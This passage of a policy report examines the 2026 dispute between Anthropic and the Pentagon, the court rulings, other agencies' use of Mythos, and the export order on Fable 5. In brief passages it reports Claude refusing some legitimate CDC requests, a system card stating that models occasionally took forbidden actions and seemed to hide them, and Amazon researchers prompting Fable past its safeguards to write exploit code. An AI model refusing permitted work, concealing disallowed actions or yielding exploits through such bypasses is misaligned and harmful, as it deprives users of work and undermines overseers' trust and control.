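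Amodei replied publicly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), promising to challenge the designation in court. But he also offered to keep supplying the department with models despite its ban, at nominal cost and with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it. This offer is weak evidence of goodwill, because Trump had threatened to punish the company if it was unhelpful.

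### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, which send disputes to different courts. The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a defence bill that Congress considered in 2010, when it worried that a global supply chain left military computers open to attack. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth used one of its provisions, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used.

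| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense, for military procurement | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's procurement |
| Risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology |
| Supplier's right to reply first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency can postpone this if national security makes the matter urgent |
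| Other steps | A risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief; a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation by the agency's heads of acquisition and information technology; a similar written finding; notice to Congress |
| What it bars | Supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Supplying the agency with the technology it has excluded, directly or as a subcontractor |
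| Who reviews it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Under the 2018 Act, a company has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 9 March, Anthropic filed there and also sued in San Francisco over the older law, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

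One definition refers to an "adversary", which suggests an enemy, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The other refers to "any person", which could include a well-meaning American company. Neither law was an obvious basis for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported the order.

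### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument applies even if Anthropic has no malicious intent. Soldiers need to know in advance that their equipment will work, and a contract that forbids certain uses makes this less certain. People can also disagree about what both of Anthropic's exclusions cover, because it is unclear how much monitoring amounts to mass surveillance, or how closely a human has to supervise a weapon before it stops being autonomous. Somebody has to settle such questions, possibly during an operation, and officials who answer to an elected president have a better claim to do so than a company does.

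The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Anthropic could not embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two exclusions. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but an officer might see it as having to ask a company for permission. Amodei insisted that Anthropic had never wanted a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond the usage policy. But a company that can grant or refuse exceptions has some say over operations,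 even if it always intends to grant them.

The government also cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government never established whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's reliability, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Neither incident involved sabotage, but the first shows that a model's built-in caution can interfere with an agency's legitimate work.

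The government's technical argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic answered that it could do neither, because an installed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests any replacement before using it. The government did not contest this and argued more narrowly that Anthropic might train a future model to follow the company's own moral views in ways the Pentagon would not notice. That concern is harder to dismiss, because tests cover only the situations that testers think of. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

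Lin thought the Pentagon was inconsistent in threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company's product as essential, and then calling the same product a danger. The Pentagon's position was less contradictory than it sounds, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a military when it is hard to replace. Still, if the Pentagon had really expected sabotage, it would hardly have wanted to force Anthropic to keep supplying the product.

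All of this supports keeping Claude, and products that other contractors build on it, out of the Pentagon's systems. It gives very little support for banning Claude at the Treasury or for stopping a defence contractor from using it in a business unrelated to defence.

### Lin's injunction and final ruling

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. The Pentagon's chief technology officer told Breaking Defense that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. This claim was partly right, because Lin could not block the designation under the 2018 Act. The government appealed the injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and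 both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In August Lin made her decision final. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violated the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

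Lin relied mostly on the government's own words to determine its motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon had acted only when the company refused its contract terms. This is a serious objection, because the refusal and the public criticism came at almost the same time. Lin gave three answers:

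- The two exclusions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic security clearances and praised its work.
- Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.
- Government lawyers had told her that the Pentagon would worry about hidden changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights were, so accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic.

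The second answer is the strongest. The third relies on what lawyers wrote months later, which is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February if Amodei had said yes.

Lin also noted that after the designation, Michael kept negotiating and other agencies used or discussed using Mythos. She thought that people who feared sabotage would have done neither.

Lin also ruled against the government on the older law. She read "adversary" to mean a covert attacker, which could not describe a company that argued openly about its contract. The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered them, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. He announced the decision on a Friday, but Michael's memo supporting it was dated the following Monday.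 Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

Under the Pentagon's rules, its under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over the job in a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule. Landau's argument for duplication applies here, because an intelligence official with no part in the negotiation might have asked whether Anthropic could switch Claude off, and the answer would have removed the memo's main concern.

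Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found too little evidence of a final decision at five agencies, including the Commerce Department, where several offices had removed Anthropic's products. She repeated that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that the White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said that the government was expected to appeal.

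### The D.C. Circuit's two decisions

On 8 April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges wrote that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk and what makes a case urgent enough to shorten the procedure, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They left these questions unanswered and weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the panel had not yet decided whether the designation was legal, and it agreed to Anthropic's request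 to hear the case quickly.

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could together justify the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

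The Pentagon had used the shortened procedure, so Anthropic could object within the agency only after the designation. Anthropic told the court on 4 June that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration. The designation remained in place, and the court combined Anthropic's second petition with the first.

On 25 September the panel rejected both petitions by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems, by its own staff or by contractors, was a risk covered by the 2018 Act. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas was particularly concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations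 to fail. The majority considered it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow certain military uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. In its view, weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and he had stayed within the limits of the Act and the Constitution.

Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin had ruled against the Pentagon on the same issue under the older law. The White House and the Pentagon did not immediately comment on the decision.

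Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Its lawyers argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the disagreement with Lin gives the full court another reason to review the case.

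### Why both rulings could stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Only the D.C. Circuit could hear a petition under the 2018 Act, so Lin could not cancel the designation made under that Act. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the president's order, the ban on contractors or the designation under the older law. Neither court has authority over the other, and appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco.

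The two rulings are also compatible in practice. After both, the Treasury could buy Claude again, and a company that built aircraft for the Pentagon could use Claude to answer its airline customers' questions, but not in its work for the Pentagon. This outcome is close to what the Pentagon's best argument justified, and not very far from what Amodei had offered in February, when he proposed to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The main difference is that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a danger to national security, when it could have just let the contract end.

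The different statutes only partly explain the conflicting rulings, because the courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin held that he had, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that he had not, although he issued both designations in the same week. The rulings can be partly reconciled because Lin judged all of the government's actions together, including two angry social media posts and a ban on ordinary commerce, while the D.C. Circuit judged only the exclusion from Pentagon systems. But Lin also found that the formal designation was itself retaliatory. One of the courts is wrong on that point, and only a higher court or the full D.C. Circuit can resolve the conflict.

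### What other companies may now keep to themselves

Anthropic's supporters warned both courts that the Pentagon's actions would make other companies more cautious. In a brief that Lin quotes, 38 employees of major AI companies predicted that the actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". One of them, CCIA, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had made contractors' position less certain. Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

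These are predictions by people who wanted Anthropic to win, and they are mostly about public debate and contract negotiations. A company that stops criticising the Pentagon in newspapers might still send full test results to the Commerce Department. The trade associations did report effects that had already occurred, such as cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, but those were business losses.

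The government denied retaliating and pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company in the meantime. She found that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, but the government had not disputed this, and the legal test did not require proof that a particular company had kept quiet.

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists the briefs filed in the D.C. Circuit. The list provides a little evidence of how other AI developers responded to the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in their personal capacities, but neither company filed its own brief. The companies may have feared the Pentagon, or they could equally have been unenthusiastic about helping a competitor.

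The documents in the case give developers better reasons to be careful than the briefs do. Michael, who received Amodei's explanations of what Claude could not safely do, also wrote the memo that called Anthropic a threat. In the disclosure inequality, the chance that a report would reach a punitive official was therefore 100%. In the memo, he counted the company's questions about a military operation as evidence against Anthropic. The government later put the full record of its decision on the public docket, including Amodei's emails, and added a news article about an angry message Amodei had written to his staff. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao treated the unpredictability of AI models as a reason to exclude them, and developers know more about that unpredictability than anyone else. A company lawyer who read all this might well advise engineers to put fewer of their doubts in writing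 when they deal with the Pentagon. Nothing in the two cases shows that any developer has done so.

The same documents also give developers a reason to tell the government more. Amodei's emails helped Anthropic in San Francisco because Lin found them respectful and hard to reconcile with the portrayal of the company as hostile. The Pentagon based its first justification on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access and change a deployed model. Anthropic corrected this in sworn statements only after it had sued, because nobody had told it what the accusation was. If a developer had already explained to the Pentagon in writing who controls a deployed model, that mistake would have been much harder to defend.

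## Other agencies' dealings with Anthropic during the Pentagon ban

President Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology applied to every federal agency, though most had no dispute with the company. Their behaviour over the following months is the best available evidence of how far the Pentagon's dispute spread. The evidence for the first week is good because agencies announced what they were doing, but much of the later evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

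### The agencies that stopped

On Monday 2 March the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told their staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Within days four agencies had told FedScoop that they had stopped using it or planned to: the Treasury, NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration.

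| Agency | What it used Claude for | Response to the order |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Its internal chatbot, StateChat | Moved the chatbot to an OpenAI model |
| Treasury | Coding | Ended all use of Anthropic's products |
| HHS | Answering staff questions | Told staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting, in a pilot project | Stopped or planned to stop |
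| NASA | Chatbots | Stopped or planned to stop |
| Energy Department | Work on nuclear safeguards, among other things | Reviewed all its contracts and uses |

*Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced his department's decision on social media and cited the president's direction. The Energy Department gave the same reason. Neither department complained about Claude's performance.

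The State Department's switch from Claude left diplomats with a model that had older information. The new model's information ended in May 2024, according to an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). A source told the outlet that the Claude version had been trained on data up to June 2025, about 13 months later.

The military, which had the complaint against Anthropic, took longer to stop using Claude because the president had given it six months. Senator Mark Kelly later challenged Emil Michael at a hearing for calling Anthropic a risk while American troops were using Claude (Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*). In the first week, Anthropic could not have turned to a friendly agency for protection, because the president was directing all of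 them. This changed on 26 March, when Judge Lin's injunction suspended the president's order and civilian agencies could legally use Claude again.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, twelve days after the injunction, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it can find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but attackers can also use it to break in, so Anthropic decided not to sell it generally. It gave access to about 40 organisations, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity, and publicly named only 12 of them.

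Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily and said its own safety policy had not required it to. The model's abilities are enough to explain the decision, and nothing in Anthropic's account connects it with the Pentagon. The decision does look a little like the over-compliance that theory predicts for a company under threat. One administration official accused the company of "fear tactics", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

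The system card is also some evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would withhold information. The company wrote that its models had on rare occasions taken actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and in even rarer cases had seemed to hide them deliberately. It also admitted finding mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Anthropic published this while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Claude could not be trusted. A lawyer concerned only with the case would probably have advised against it. But Anthropic had published system cards for earlier models, so not publishing one would have attracted attention, and outsiders can't tell what the company cut.

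Anthropic also told officials about Mythos before it told the public. The company said it had briefed senior officials, including staff at CISA, on what the model could do for attackers and defenders (Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Axios reported a similar statement that also named the Commerce Department. Both reports rely on Anthropic's word, but the company was at least willing to say publicly that it was sharing information with a government it was suing.

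### The Treasury and the White House

Bessent had ended all use of Anthropic's products on 2 March. On 7 April he and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risks from Mythos and similar models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A week later the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, was hoping to get Mythos so his staff could look for vulnerabilities. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes this to a Bloomberg story with one anonymous source, but Axios independently reported that the Treasury was negotiating for access.

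Other agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and the office replied by email that it was looking into the matter. On 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In statements about the meeting, Anthropic called the discussion "productive" and the White House called it "productive and constructive". Neither statement, as Axios quoted it, mentioned the Pentagon or promised anyone access. An anonymous source said that both sides had entered the meeting trying to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government.

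Bessent seems to have mattered more than most officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who was not usually involved in AI policy, was receptive to his worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that this helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The government still had not settled on one policy in early May, when Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another tried to expand agencies' access to them.

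### The NSA had the model and CISA did not

Two days after the White House meeting, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two sources. Only one of them said that use of the model had spread more widely within the Pentagon. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model.

In June the press reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, meaning breaking into other people's systems (Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The engineers were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications, according to Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Both articles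 relay the same earlier report, so they count as one piece of evidence. If that report is right, the NSA's terms differed from those in the April system card, which allowed partners to use the model only for defence. But Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work already permitted offensive use.

Later reports make the NSA's use more credible. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, when the White House restricted it in June. The same month, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, recounting a private conversation with the NSA's director, gave a more dramatic version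 in which the model broke into almost all such systems within hours. *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, from the newsletter Virtual Uncle, points out that no official NSA statement supported his account. The closest thing to official confirmation that the government used the model is Lin's August ruling, which mentioned agencies' dealings with Mythos.

CISA had no dispute with Anthropic and a much more obvious need to know about software flaws, since it helps protect power plants and banks. Yet in April it had no access to Mythos, according to two Axios sources. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, and its acting director had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like." Axios could not say whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get Mythos. By July CISA was using the model to scan government code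 for flaws, according to sources cited in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

### What happened to the testing at Commerce

Most of these agencies wanted Mythos as a tool, and an agency can use a model without learning much about its risks. The safety projects therefore need to be discussed separately.

Within the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration was among the first offices to give up Claude, but a few weeks later CAISI was reportedly testing Anthropic's Mythos. An agency can replace one chatbot with another, but it can only find out what Mythos can do by testing it. Even the official who complained of "fear tactics" told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

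In May, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026) warned that the Pentagon dispute might complicate any evaluation agreement between Commerce and Anthropic. CAISI did not mention Anthropic when it announced its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (The Standard, *Microsoft xAI and Google will share AI models with US govt*). This omission is weak evidence of a rupture, because Anthropic's 2024 agreement was reportedly still in effect, and OpenAI, in the same position, was not among the new signatories either.

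The quality of the testing is much harder to judge. In the system card, Anthropic thanks outside groups, "including government organizations", for testing Mythos on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but does not name them there. They may have included CAISI, its British counterpart or both. CAISI does not appear to have published any results for Mythos Preview, so there is no public record of which version it received, how long it had to test it or whether Anthropic's engineers answered its questions.

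### The nuclear partnership

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its work with Anthropic was unusual because the government had the information the company needed. A private company can't easily write its own test to tell dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, because much of what distinguishes them is secret.

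NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy or medicine. Anthropic, the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into these two kinds. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was running on real Claude traffic by August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

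After the president's order, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The wording was broad enough to cover the nuclear project, which had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. There seems to be no public record of how the review ended or whether the NNSA kept working with Anthropic. The contents list of the Mythos system card has sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the nuclear work ended, because the outside testing that Anthropic mentions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

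Anthropic could presumably have kept running the classifier without the NNSA, but improving it would have been harder. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, and the classifier misjudged 4% of the dangerous conversations and 4% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 42 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught. Reducing that number probably requires more help from people who know nuclear secrets. If the review did stop the joint work, the harm would have come slowly, as the classifier's warning signs went out of date, and few outsiders would have noticed.

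### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department chose the AI researcher Collin Burns to lead CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. He had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic.

A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. By the department's account, it picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and briefings. The Washington Post reported instead that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

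The two accounts could both be true, since a department that has just received such an instruction may well describe it as a change of direction. If the Post is right, Commerce wanted Burns and the White House overruled it. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and asked for the specific justification (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026)).

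A reasonable objection to Burns was that he had just left Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests. As director, he might have favoured the company, or rivals might have suspected him of doing so. But the department's public statement did not mention a conflict of interest.

According to the Post, hostility to Anthropic affected who ran another agency's safety work. Whether the Pentagon's quarrel caused this is less clear. Some officials disliked the company's leaders for their politics and their warnings about AI, and might have objected to Burns even without that quarrel. There is also no evidence that Burns's removal changed how CAISI tested Anthropic's models. The White House was negotiating with Anthropic's chief executive that same month, so it was apparently more willing to deal with the company than to employ someone who used to work there.

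Fall had no known connection to Anthropic, but he resigned in July after only three months. Axios confirmed the resignation with the Commerce Department, and Khanna cited press reports that the White House had pushed him out too. CAISI's unstable leadership was therefore not only due to concerns about one company. Burns's removal may have made developers less candid with CAISI, because a director who had worked at two of them would have known what their engineers worry about and which questions they would rather not answer. Other researchers at these companies may also have concluded that a job at CAISI was not worth the risk, although nobody has produced evidence of this.

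### Separate channels or a useful product

One explanation for Anthropic's recovery in April is that officials kept the Pentagon dispute separate from their other dealings with the company. The best evidence is that CAISI's testing agreement survived. It rested on the government's need to understand new models, whatever officials thought of their developers. Anthropic's briefings before the launch of Mythos also fit this explanation, as does the reported effort to keep the dispute separate at the White House meeting.

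But there was no such separation in the first week of March, when agencies with no complaint against Anthropic dropped its products because the president told them to. The injunction restored the separation legally. Separate channels also can't explain why the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had Mythos in April while CISA, which is not, did not have it.

Officials mostly gave a simpler explanation, that they wanted what Anthropic had built. One told Axios that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic, and gave the example of the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has no use for autonomous weapons. During the February negotiations, a Pentagon official had said the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good." Another official, far more critical of the company, said Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the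 government" and was succeeding. This is close to the theory's prediction that a company in a dispute will look for a friendly agency, though Anthropic would have had good reason to warn officials about such a model even without a dispute.

The injunction and the release of Mythos came too close together to fully separate their effects. The injunction made it lawful for civilian agencies to return to Anthropic, and Mythos gave them a reason to. But in April, agencies reportedly asked for Mythos, not the ordinary chatbots they had given up in March. This suggests that Anthropic regained access to senior officials mainly because Mythos was useful, while the separate channel mattered more for CAISI's testing.

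A weaker company could not count on the same treatment. If the Pentagon had designated a developer whose best model was a year behind its rivals', the Treasury would still have cancelled its contracts, but its next product would not have alarmed any bank, and the White House chief of staff would have had little reason to meet its chief executive. The company could still have sued, but it would have had to stay in business until the court ruled. According to TechSpot, Anthropic said that the government's actions had led to hundreds of millions of dollars in cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts. A small firm that expected losses that large would have more reason than Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms and to keep quiet about its models' faults.

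Anthropic's usefulness to agencies did not reliably protect it. Agencies wanted Mythos for its abilities, but those same abilities made officials want a say over who else could have it. Claims Journal reported that by early May the White House had opposed the company's plan to give more organisations access.

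## The export order on Fable 5 and the commitments that ended it

The dispute over who could use Mythos continued into June. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to which Anthropic wanted to give access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecom company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA, which was reportedly using Mythos, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next model. If that is right, some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before anyone had found a flaw in the new one.

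### The launch and Amazon's report

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, which passed risky questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release, and officials had not objected, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Officials tested the model, but no law required their approval and there is no evidence that they gave it, so CEPA, a think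 tank, went too far when it later described the model as "reviewed and cleared by the government".

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable that same week. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offered Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and was one of the first companies to get Mythos. The researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government on Thursday 11 June.

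Accounts differ on how that happened. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else, and that White House officials suggested he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Another person familiar with the discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

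### The calls of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to decide what to do. Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, much less dangerous than a way to remove all the safeguards. The officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a copy of the Politico story, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

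Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. A US official told Axios that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction. When Amodei read the letter, he realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick back, who told him that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

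Lutnick required Anthropic to get a separate licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by News Times (2026), *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He did not order the company to shut anything down.

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking users abroad, because it also had to block foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German engineer in Ohio. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

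Checking Anthropic's own account holders would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the restriction also applied to people who used the models through other companies' software. If an American bank had built Fable into its coding tools, Anthropic might have seen only the bank's account and not the Indian programmer using them. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, presumably including some who would otherwise have worked on the fix.

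Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's export bureau impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without writing a public rule (Lawfare). The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

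The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. A person who sends Fable a question also never receives the model itself, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can partly copy a model by training their own on its answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead. Its newest product was offline, it had just filed for a stock market listing, and it had already been suing the Pentagon since March.

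### What officials and the company said about the finding

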